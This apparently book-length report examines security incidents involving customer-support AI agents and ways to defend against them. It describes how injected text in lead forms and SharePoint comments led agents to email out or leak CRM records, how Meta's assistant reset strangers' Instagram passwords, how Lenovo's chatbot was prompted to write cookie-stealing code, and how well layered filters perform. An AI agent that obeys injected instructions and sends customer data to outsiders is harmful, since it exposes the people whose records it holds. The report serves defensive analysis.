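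Salesforce allowed images only from a list of trusted domains, which should have prevented this. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale, and says it affected only organisations with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma reported it on 28 July, and Salesforce had tightened its checks on trusted addresses by 8 September, according to Information Security Buzz.

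Another security firm, Capsule, disclosed two similar flaws on 15 April 2026. One, PipeLeak, again started with text in a Salesforce lead form. This time the agent sent the stolen records with its own email tool, which the checks on trusted addresses didn't cover. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that one form entry was enough to extract the records of many leads. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that the employee who asked about the lead saw no sign that data had left the company. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team never reached a limit on how much the agent would send.

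Salesforce called the way the data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that makes a human confirm the agent's actions. Paz objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval isn't really an agent. He is right about approving every operation, but a company could require approval only for emails that send customer records to outside addresses, which an agent that processes leads should rarely need to send. Claw Times reports that Salesforce has since fixed this scenario and made human confirmation the default for emails.

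The other flaw, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms from SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. An attacker typed a fake system message into a public comment field, and the software joined the comment to the agent's instructions. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in other lists and emailed them to the attacker. The attack worked even though the attacker could only imitate a role label in ordinary text, whereas the forged system messages that Kaya and colleagues studied carried a false role label in the request to the model.

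Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the email went out anyway. Separate software meant to stop confidential data from leaving the company didn't react, because the agent sent the email through an approved Outlook action. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat's headline suggests that data still leaked after the fix, and Claw Times reports the story that way. But VentureBeat's article describes only the leak in Capsule's tests and doesn't show that the fix failed.

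Like Zenity, Capsule gains from publicity about such flaws. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that the company published its findings as it launched. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak and gave it a CVE number, which identifies it in the public register of software vulnerabilities, so Capsule isn't the only source for that finding. Salesforce acknowledged the injection problem but had not assigned PipeLeak a CVE number when Capsule published its findings.

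In September, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported a further set of weaknesses in Agentforce, called SalesBleed, that exposed customer data to attackers through prompt injection. Here the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a website's server. An attacker who owns a domain can receive the DNS queries about it, so data placed in the name being looked up reaches the attacker even if no page or image loads.

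Within about a year, reports described three ways to get data out of Agentforce, through an image, an email and a directory query. Salesforce's known fixes blocked particular routes or added a human check to them. In the ForcedLeak and PipeLeak attacks, the agent needed to handle only one new lead but could read many others. If Salesforce's customers had limited the agent to that lead, an attacker could have extracted little more by any route than the text they had typed into the form.

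### Whether anyone took real customer data

None of these reports documents the theft of real customers' data. Zenity's replica used a sandbox, and Tenable's agent held invented records. Noma and Capsule demonstrated their attacks as researchers and reported them to the vendors.

*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the two flaws from April 2026 as "exploited in practice". An AI system wrote that text and seems to have mistaken Capsule's tests for real attacks. In MITRE's official record of the Microsoft flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none".

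CISA made that assessment on 24 January 2026, almost three months before Capsule published, so it can't rule out later attacks on other agents with the same weakness. It also doesn't cover Salesforce. In August 2025, Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice, but that statement is more than a year old, and Zenity had just attacked Google's own assistant when Google made it.

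A company might not notice such a theft. The agent reads records it has permission to read and sends them with a tool it normally uses, so every step looks like routine work in the logs. Office 365 for IT Pros warns that one email with 500 customer records would be very hard to find among an agent's ordinary activity. VentureBeat recommends that companies whose Copilot Studio agents process SharePoint forms search their logs from the weeks between Capsule's discovery and Microsoft's fix. That search is easier if the email tool logs each recipient and the number of records attached. If an agent should write only to colleagues, any email to an outside address is reason to investigate.

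## Meta's account recovery assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

The attacks on Salesforce and Microsoft agents were demonstrations by researchers, but in spring 2026 attackers used Meta's support assistant to take over real Instagram accounts. They asked it to reset the password of someone else's account and gave their own email address.

### What Meta told the attorneys general

On 5 June 2026, Meta reported the breach to several US states. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), addressed to Nebraska's attorney general, describes High Touch Support, an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. Software should have rejected the request if that address didn't match the one on the account, but because of a bug it didn't, and the link went to whatever address the person had typed. An attacker could then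 set a new password and log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone.

An attacker who logged in could read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Meta wrote that it didn't know what information, if any, the attackers had viewed.

The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later, which works out to an average of about 460 people a day.

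News outlets disagree on whether 20,225 is a minimum or a maximum. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, the first report on the Maine filing, gives the figure as "at least" 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) uses "at least" in one paragraph and "upper bound" in another. Meta's letter suggests it is a maximum. In the letter, Meta counts 37 people in Nebraska who had no 2FA, whose passwords someone reset through the tool, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of them may have used the tool themselves. But the count leaves out anyone with 2FA whose password an attacker changed without getting into the account, so the number of people affected in some way could be higher.

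It is also unclear where these people live. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) assumes that they are all in the United States. Maine, with about 1.4 million inhabitants, and Nebraska, with about 2 million, each had roughly 20 victims per million. At that rate, the whole country would have had 6,000 to 7,000 victims. Either the attackers concentrated on other states, which is possible if they chose accounts for their usernames, or many of the victims live abroad.

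### Attackers who simply asked

404 Media made the attack public on 1 June in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*. Videos on the messaging service Telegram showed the method. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attacker who used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account owner's home. The attacker then started a password reset, opened a chat with Meta's assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address.

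According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot to reset*, the assistant sent a code to the new address. The attacker typed the code into the chat, and a password reset button appeared. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

Meta's letter mentions a reset link but not linking a new address or typing in a code. The two versions may describe different steps of one process, and both involve the same flaw. The code proved only that the attacker could read a mailbox the attacker had chosen, not that the mailbox belonged to the account's owner.

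Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. They claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Press accounts also list the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force among the victims. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed someone had hacked the White House account but disputed that the attacker used this method.

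The start and end dates are uncertain too. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, when Meta rolled the assistant out widely. They may have discussed it for weeks before anyone used it, or Meta may have missed the earliest attacks.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but users reported new takeovers the next day. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* relays a claim from Telegram that Meta had only hidden a button and that scripts could still reach the assistant. Nobody has verified this, and Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on the day it identified the attacks. Meta was also sending users password reset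 notices and security questions at the time, which some may have mistaken for another attack.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

Meta wrote that attackers could log in only to accounts without 2FA. The hackers who released the video also said their method had failed on every account with a second factor. But Engadget cites security researchers who said it also worked on accounts with 2FA. Jane Manchun Wong, an app researcher who used to work at Meta, reported losing a secondary account that had 2FA on. IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026) notes the disagreement without settling it.

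Part of it may come from confusing two kinds of code. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. But the code in the video was sent to the attacker's new address to confirm that address, and wasn't the second factor the owner had set up.

The order of events could explain some of the other reports. As Meta describes it, the attacker resets the password first, and 2FA only blocks the login that follows. Owners with 2FA could therefore have found that their old passwords no longer worked and reasonably concluded they had been hacked, even though the attacker never got in.

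This doesn't explain Wong's report if someone did take control of the protected account. Still, 2FA probably stopped most attempts. Meta had a reason to play down the breach and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate what their method could do, but both said the method failed against 2FA.

### A missing check or a manipulated model

Meta attributes the breach to a bug in ordinary software. It wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". By this account, the model worked as intended when it passed on a request that the server should have rejected.

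Others blame the model. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security firm Sophos, called the incident a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Guardian. Ian Goldin of Black Lotus Labs, a threat research group, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can be persuaded and tricked as easily as human support staff.

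There is little evidence that the assistant was manipulated. The message in the video that 404 Media describes contained a username, a new address and a polite request. It didn't claim any special authority or try to replace the assistant's instructions. It would count as direct prompt injection only if Meta had instructed the model to refuse such requests, and Meta's letter mentions no such instruction. The false location deceived Instagram's automated defences but may not have affected the model's decision. Willison thinks the attack hardly qualifies as injection. It better fits the description of a confused deputy, because the assistant could start a reset on any account and used that power for a stranger.

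Willison argues that Meta should never have let a support bot carry out a complete account takeover in one conversation. This would be a design error even if the model had behaved perfectly and there had been no bug, because the security of each account depended on a single comparison in the code.

### What the chat added

A web form that asked for a username and an email address, but never checked the address against the account, would also have let anyone get a reset link. This supports Meta's explanation, since the attack would work without a language model.

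A typical "forgot password" form asks for a username and sends a reset link to the address already on file, so the person filling it in can't redirect the link. In a chat, visitors can type anything, and Meta's system let an address from the conversation be used as the link's destination. The software around the assistant therefore needed a check on that address, which the form doesn't need.

The chat may also have made the missing check harder to notice, because an assistant that sends a code and waits for the user to type it in appears to be verifying identity. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes Meta as saying in March that it was "rigorously testing" its AI support systems. But one test with an address that didn't belong to the account would probably have exposed the bug.

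Human agents can also be unreliable, as Goldin's comparison suggests. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but the same article describes how thieves used to bribe telecom employees to move a victim's phone number to another SIM card. Still, an employee can handle only so many calls and might become suspicious after several requests for short, valuable usernames, whereas the assistant could process hundreds of such requests a day.

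Meta's planned repair would also largely resolve Willison's criticism, because it would matter much less whether the model could be manipulated. If the server sends reset links only to the address on file, the assistant can do no more than an ordinary "forgot password" page. Even an attacker with complete control of the model could use this tool only to send the owner an unwanted email.

### Why account recovery is the hardest case

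The repair turns away people whose address isn't on file, including some genuine owners. Anyone who can still read mail at the old address can use the ordinary reset page. The owners who most need an assistant have lost access to that mailbox or had a thief replace the address. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security describes relinking a lost email address as one of the assistant's jobs. If that is right, Meta can't restore this service by matching addresses alone, because owners and thieves would both be asking to link a new address.

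When a customer asks about an order, the company can require a login and limit the assistant to that customer's orders, but a person who needs account recovery can't log in. Under David C's rule that the model's privileges should match the visitor's, the assistant would have only a stranger's privileges and couldn't change a password. The company therefore has to let people start recovery before they have proved who they are, and withhold the account until it has better proof.

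A mistake in account recovery also does more harm than a mistake in an order lookup, which reveals one order. A wrongly granted recovery gives the attacker the owner's login, and every tool that checks who is logged in will then treat the attacker as the owner. Limiting the assistant to the logged-in customer's records therefore no longer protects the owner.

Meta's system relied partly on location, which Quartz (2026) calls an authorisation signal. Engadget quotes a December post in which Meta said it had become better at recognising familiar devices and places. Suppose 95% of owners ask for help from their usual area, and 1% of strangers ask from that same area. An owner is then 95 times as likely to match as a stranger. Once attackers know about the check and use a VPN, nearly all of them match too, so a match is no longer evidence of ownership. An unfamiliar location can still be a reason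 for more caution.

Suppose an account recovery check accepts 99% of owners and 1% of impostors. If 900 owners and 100 impostors apply, nine owners stay locked out and one impostor gets an account. If a script then submits 100,000 false requests for different accounts, the check gives away about 1,000 more. The company can demand more proof, but this shuts out more owners, because those who have lost their phone as well as their email may be unable to provide it.

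Meta had reasons to make recovery easier. *Class Action Complaint* (2024), a lawsuit filed that September, accuses it of doing nothing for users who lose their accounts to hackers, after it cut its support staff. The plaintiffs cite a letter in which state attorneys general told Meta that complaints about account takeovers had risen sharply. TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me* describes how Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of photos and contacts when Meta disabled her accounts. Even after paying for faster service, she could reach only a chatbot. Her case shows how much an owner can lose when nobody is available to correct a mistake, although it didn't involve a hack.

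Delaying account changes can reduce the harm from a wrong decision. The assistant could open a recovery request, and ordinary software could notify the old email address and every logged-in device, then wait a few days before changing anything. An owner who still used the account could cancel the request. A genuine owner who had lost access to their email would wait longer, and an abandoned account would get little protection because the warning might go unseen. The Obama White House account, for example, had posted nothing since 2017. After the delay, the company would still need some proof of identity before handing over the account.

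### Remedies and what happened next

Besides switching off the tool, Meta cancelled all reset links requested through the faulty route. It put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told users to reset their passwords through verified channels. The checkpoint keeps a thief out, but the owner has to pass it too, and the thief may have changed the account's contact details. Meta doesn't explain in its letter how it tells owners from thieves. Some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

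The Maine entry gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, almost three weeks after the discovery, and records that Meta offered no identity theft protection.

Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It is unclear whether the tool has returned. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish article that refers to events in September 2026, reports that account recovery help started in the United States and Canada and that Meta plans to extend it to more countries. The article doesn't report that Meta has switched the tool back on, and the plan may date from the original launch. It also calls the number of hijacked accounts unknown, although Meta had reported it in June.

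It is also unclear whether the breach has led to a lawsuit or an official investigation. The 2024 complaint predates the breach and concerns Meta's treatment of earlier victims. ClassActionU, a website that recruits plaintiffs, tells affected users that they may be eligible to join a class action, but that doesn't mean anyone has filed one.

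## Staff consoles, chat logs and hosting platforms

The attackers who targeted Meta got what they wanted during the chat itself, but a conversation also reaches other people and systems. An employee may open it in a support console (the web page where staff read and answer chats), a database keeps a copy, and outside suppliers handle the text. An attacker can use any of these routes even if the assistant knows only public information and has no tools.

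### Lenovo's assistant and the employee's browser

The AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 report by Cybernews, a news site with its own security researchers. The researchers tested Lena, Lenovo's website support assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They got Lena to write web code into its answer with one message of about 400 characters, which opened with an ordinary question about a laptop and then asked for the answer in a particular format.

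Lenovo's chat page treated Lena's answers as part of the web page instead of as text to display, so the browser ran any code they contained. In this kind of flaw, called cross-site scripting (XSS), an outsider's code runs inside a page that the user trusts. The code in Lena's answer sent the browser's session cookies to a server the researchers controlled. A session cookie is a string that a website gives a browser at login, and anyone who copies it can often act as the logged-in user without a password.

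Lenovo's server saved the answer as part of the conversation. If an attacker then asked for a human, the employee who took over would load that conversation, and the same code would run in a browser logged in to the support system. With the employee's cookie, the attacker could have read other customers' chats. Eurostar's display flaw ran code only in the tester's own browser.

The researchers demonstrated that Lena would write the code and that cookies reached their server. They wrote that transferring the chat to a human gives the attacker the employee's cookies, but they didn't report using those cookies to log in to Lenovo's support system. They suggested that an attacker might also be able to run commands on the company's computers, but said they hadn't tried. Code in a web page normally can't do that, so the attacker would probably need a second flaw.

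Lenovo confirmed the XSS vulnerability and said it had fixed it. Its statement doesn't mention employees' sessions. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, writes that nothing suggests criminals accessed customer data. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot*, however, says it is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before the researchers reported it.

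Websites can mark a session cookie so that code in the page can't read it. That would have stopped this theft, but the code could still have sent requests from the employee's open page, and the browser would have attached the cookie automatically. Stopping the code from running at all is safer.

### Displaying answers as plain text

Yellow.ai, which supplies support assistants to companies such as Sony, Hyundai and Domino's, did this after the same researchers found a similar flaw in one of its chatbots. They reported it on 5 August 2025. Cybernews writes that by 11 September the company had changed its software so that browsers showed generated code as ordinary text. The chatbot would still write malicious code for anyone who asked, but browsers no longer ran it.

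Cybernews describes the chatbot as the one Yellow.ai uses to talk with its own customers, but Yellow.ai replied after publication that the flaw was limited to an experimental test widget for internal use, and that no customer data or customer deployments were affected. It also said the researchers could reach only their own session cookies. That fits the published evidence, because the article presents the theft of an employee's session as something an attacker could do next. Cybernews couldn't tell whether Yellow.ai's clients used the same software.

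Programmers call the repair *escaping*. In HTML, the character "<" marks the start of a piece of code, so the software replaces it with a short sequence that the browser displays as "<" but doesn't treat as code. The company has to do this everywhere the conversation appears, including the customer's window, the staff console, the ticket system and any email notification, because code that does nothing in one of them may run in another. If the company wants bold type or links in its answers, the display software can permit a few harmless formats and allow links only to the company's own pages.

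The Lenovo researchers also recommend restricting which characters visitors may type. This suits a support assistant poorly, because a customer may need to paste an error message full of brackets, and an attacker can describe the code in plain words and have the model write it. Their advice to use a content security policy is more useful. The policy is sent with the page and lists the addresses from which the browser may load scripts and images. It can also block attempts to leak customer data by hiding it in an image address, as long as somebody maintains the list. ForcedLeak got past Salesforce's list of trusted domains through one that had expired.

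### How one Dialogflow chatbot could reach others

Escaping protects the people who read a conversation, but it can't help if someone has taken over the platform that runs the assistant. In July 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build chat and voice assistants. The flaw could have let an attacker who controlled one assistant take control of others. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how it worked.

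Dialogflow lets developers add their own Python programs, called Code Blocks, to an assistant's playbook (its set of steps for handling a conversation). Google runs these programs on its own servers. All the assistants with Code Blocks in one Google Cloud project (a group of a company's cloud resources) shared a single environment there. A Code Block could overwrite the file that ran every Code Block in that environment.

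Varonis wrote a Code Block that replaced the shared file with an altered version. From then on, each message that triggered the file also ran the researchers' code. The code could read the whole conversation and send it to an outside server. It could also replace the assistant's reply with the attacker's text, such as a request to log in again, and then collect the password the customer typed. The attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards, so the settings page would look normal while the altered file kept running.

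The attacker needed permission to edit the playbooks of at least one assistant, so a visitor typing into the chat couldn't have done any of this. Suppose the furniture retailer had hired a contractor to maintain a small chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, in the same project as the assistant that handles orders. The contractor, or someone who had stolen the contractor's login, could have read the order conversations as well.

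Varonis writes that an attacker could take over every agent in the project. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) limits this to agents with Code Blocks, which matches the mechanism, since the others had no reason to use the altered file. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* found no separate Google advisory, so the evidence for the spread between assistants comes from Varonis alone, though Google has not disputed it.

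Varonis knows of no attack that used the flaw before the fix, and a Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* that Google knew of none against its customers. This is only limited evidence that none occurred, because Google's logs did not record the overwritten file or the injected code. They did record edits to playbooks, so an attack would have left some trace. Google told Axios that customers need not act, but Varonis writes that both companies recommend checking past playbook edits. Checking has little downside for a company that used Code Blocks before Google completed the fix in June 2026, about seven months after Varonis reported the flaw.

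Dialogflow has had other flaws of this type. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes one, fixed in February 2025, that let a developer with certain editing rights on one agent gain rights over the project. VulDB's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX 2026 Playbook Import authorization* describes another, fixed in March 2026, that let a user with specific roles potentially take over the whole project by importing a malicious playbook.

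After three such flaws, a company should assume that anyone who can edit one assistant may be able to reach everything else in the same project. A public assistant should therefore have its own project and service identity, separate from the company's other systems. This separation wouldn't have kept the attacker out of the conversations of the assistant they could already edit, so the company also has to keep the number of editors small.

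Varonis also found that the shared environment could freely access the internet, even when the customer had used Google's controls to keep data inside a perimeter. A company can't assume that its network rules apply to code that a supplier runs for it.

### What customers put in the transcript

An assistant that searches only public help pages still produces a private archive of chat transcripts. The company can choose what goes into its knowledge base but not what customers type. A customer arranging a sofa repair may mention a card number, a health problem that makes it hard to move furniture, or the hours when the house is empty. The transcript may also contain the results of order lookups and the answers to identity questions.

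A support chatbot's logs can end up with a company the customer has never heard of. 302.ai, based in Hong Kong, resells access to models from many developers through one account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the company left 17.6 million files in a storage folder that anyone online could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates, home addresses and contact details that users had probably typed in themselves. Some logs were support conversations from the chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer.

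The researchers discovered the folder on 2 August 2026, told 302.ai on 11 August and found it closed on 8 September. They have no evidence that criminals copied the files. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, which covered the leak in October, notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the folder had been open before August. It calls the company's response prompt, although closing the folder took up to four weeks. Cybernews doesn't give the number of support conversations or name the manufacturer.

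Another exposure involved Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding three publicly accessible databases with about 3.7 million records of customer conversations, including names, addresses and phone numbers. SC Media breaks these down into more than 2.1 million text files about scheduling, nearly 1.4 million audio recordings, over 200,000 spreadsheet logs and over 54,000 complete chats, dating from 2024 to 2026. Some recordings captured sound that customers hadn't chosen to share with the company. According to Wharton, the business school, these ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended.

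Both exposures happened because somebody had left storage open, a mistake companies were making long before they had chatbots. The storage was full of conversations with the assistant, but neither exposure required an attack on a language model.

### How long to keep transcripts

If a company deletes transcripts after R days and an attacker can read the storage for T days, the attacker can copy R + T days of conversations, made up of the R days already stored and the T days added during the exposure. The 302.ai folder was open for up to 37 days after the researchers found it. An attacker who kept copying files for 37 days would get 767 days of conversations if the company kept logs for two years, but only 67 if it kept them for 30 days.

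The calculation applies only if every copy is deleted on schedule. Deleting the doll manufacturer's own logs after a month would not have deleted 302.ai's. A company needs the same time limit in its contracts with the chatbot's supplier and the model provider, and preferably an option for them to store no conversations.

Deleting chat logs quickly can leave companies without records they need. Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's mistake almost three months after Moffatt's conversation, and by then a 30-day deletion rule would have erased the airline's copy. Logs also help companies prove that a customer got a discount by trickery, or spot someone who spreads an extraction attack over several months.

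Most of these purposes don't require everything the customer typed. The company can delete full transcripts after a few weeks, except those in an open dispute, and keep a smaller record for longer. If that record includes the date, the order number, the identifier of any clause the assistant quoted and any action it took, the company can find every customer who received a wrong deadline. To detect slow extraction, the company needs a list of the chunks each session retrieved, which it can store without the customer's questions.

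Software can also remove some secrets before saving a message. It can detect card numbers and access keys by their pattern, but it will miss a customer's remark that their house is empty.

### How Drift's access to customer databases became a route

The largest known theft in this group did involve criminals and real customer data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of it. The software company Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot for sales and marketing websites. From as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce databases. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

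Google was investigating the theft and had never been a Drift customer. Larsen and colleagues state that nobody breached Google Workspace itself, though on 9 August the attackers used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Workspace accounts belonging to Drift customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

The tokens were OAuth tokens. When a company connects Drift to its Salesforce database, an administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues a token that Drift sends with each later request. Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep* explains that Drift connects to customer databases to capture and track sales opportunities. The token keeps working when nobody is chatting, and Salesforce accepts it from whoever holds it, without a password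 or a second factor.

Salesloft stored its customers' tokens in its own cloud environment. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports the company's finding that the attackers had been in its GitHub account, where it kept code, from as early as March 2025. They then moved to Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests that the code contained keys to that environment, but says that parts of its account are speculation. Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

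The internet company Cloudflare used Drift to let anyone visiting its website contact it. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attackers first entered its Salesforce database on 12 August, studied it for several days and returned on 17 August to copy the text of its support cases. The copying took just over three minutes. Some cases were conversations with customers and others held staff members' internal comments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send passwords or keys, but it found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program act on a customer's account, in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

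The token opened the database directly, so nobody had to deceive the chatbot. A visitor trying to extract the same cases through the chat window would have had to get past the model and whatever limits Drift placed on it. The exposure depended on what the supplier could read, which was far more than a website chatbot needs to pass on a visitor's question.

### Narrow and expiring tokens

Okta, which sells login systems, also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce database. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* attributes their failure mainly to a rule that accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is Okta's account of its own success, but it is useful because the attackers used the same kind of token against Cloudflare and succeeded. The rule would not stop attackers who sent their requests from the supplier's own servers, because those addresses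 are approved.

Expiry gives limited protection against stolen credentials. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its connected services every week. The attackers had access to its database for about four and a half days, which could fall between two weekly replacements, and the export took minutes. They also stole refresh tokens, which many OAuth systems issue for obtaining new access tokens without a login. Short-lived access tokens therefore help little if refresh tokens are stored with them. Replacing both still shuts out thieves who wait before using them, and it disables forgotten tokens.

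Limiting what the token can do helps more. A chat product that passes on enquiries needs permission to create a new contact or support case, and perhaps to check whether a contact already exists. It doesn't need to read old cases or export records in bulk. If Drift's account at Cloudflare had only been able to create cases, the thieves could have filled the database with junk but couldn't have copied the support text. A product that needs to read customer records can use a lookup that returns one record at a time, with a daily limit close to the normal number of chats.

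Companies had reason to make these changes quickly. Starting in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens for Salesforce databases from a second supplier, Gainsight, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. A company that had disconnected Drift but left its other suppliers' permissions unchanged would have been no safer from that attack.

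## What filters and hardened prompts can stop

A strict system prompt, filters on the assistant's input and output, and a model that resists the attacks that get past them each stop some attacks, but each also fails in a predictable way. If these layers together made the assistant hard enough to fool, it might safely keep broad access, and the company could avoid redesigning its tokens, lookups and tools.

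### Four layers and how each fails

The easiest layer to add is a stricter system prompt, but the model may not always follow its rules. In the plugin simulation, strict rules stopped visitors from getting free programs written but did not reduce misuse of the Slack tool. Some operators repeat the rules after the visitor's message, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as a modest improvement that doesn't address indirect injection. The model also can't reliably enforce a rule such as "discuss an order only with its owner", because it can't check who is typing and has to rely on what the visitor claims.

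An input filter examines each message before the model reads it. Some filters search for known attack phrases, and others use a small model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary questions. Both tend to miss unfamiliar wording. David C advises designers to be wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A filter on visitors' messages also misses instructions hidden in a review or an old ticket. The company can also scan retrieved text, but Xu and colleagues found that defences at this stage often rely on planted text looking out of place, while many attackers now write it to blend in with the knowledge base.

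Developers also train models to rank the operator's instructions above the visitor's. This training can work against wording that no filter has seen, because the model has learned a general priority instead of a list of phrases. It fails when the software mislabels a message, as some plugins do. It also helps only when two instructions conflict, so it doesn't help against a request for a neighbour's order if the system prompt has no rule about other people's orders.

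An output check compares the finished answer with confidential text and blocks close matches. It can miss a summary or translation that contains the same information. Unless other software identifies the visitor, the check also can't distinguish between giving an address to the customer who lives there and giving it to a stranger. It runs too late to stop tool use, since the assistant may already have issued a refund or sent an email before producing a harmless-looking answer.

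### Three layers on a simulated support chatbot

Ahmed and colleagues measured how much such layers achieve together. They built a chatbot with a customer support role and a system prompt that told it to keep the prompt secret, stay in its role and stick to customer support. It searched 500 public product documents and help pages and retrieved three chunks per question. They ran it with GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and added three layers of defence:

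- Layer 1 screens the visitor's message. It undoes simple disguises such as encoded text, looks for known attack phrases and then has a small classifier estimate how likely the message is to be an attack.
- Layer 2 labels each part of the prompt as system, retrieved or user text and tells the model to obey the system text above the rest. It also scans retrieved chunks for attack phrases.
- Layer 3 checks the answer for similarity to the system prompt, for signs that the model has accepted a new role, for harmful content and for departures from the expected style.

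The researchers took 612 attacks from two public benchmarks and wrote 188 more. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each one twice and kept 1,440 paraphrases after discarding the weak ones. These total 2,240 attacks, but their table of the final dataset lists 2,840, and they don't explain the difference. They trained the classifier on 80% of the data and calculated the results on 284 held-out attacks and 224 held-out legitimate questions. Of those attacks, 184 came from the visitor and 100 from retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the three models.

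| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 (message screening) | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| 2 (labelled prompt) | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| 3 (answer checks) | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The researchers ran NeMo Guardrails, an open-source filter system, with its default settings. It let 35.1% of attacks succeed and interfered with 8.4% of legitimate questions.

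The three layers together added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds, and no more than 97.4 milliseconds for 95% of questions. Ahmed and colleagues put the model's own response time at 300 to 2,000 milliseconds, so a customer would hardly notice the added delay. However, they timed one question at a time, and a busy server might be slower.

In percentage points, the combined effect of the layers is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, not larger as Ahmed and colleagues write. Used alone, the layers reduced the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, a total of 79.6, while all three together reduced it by 60.1. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same share of attacks whether or not the others are on. That would leave a success rate of 71.4% × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.54, or about 17%, so the measured 11.3% is still better than independent layers would give.

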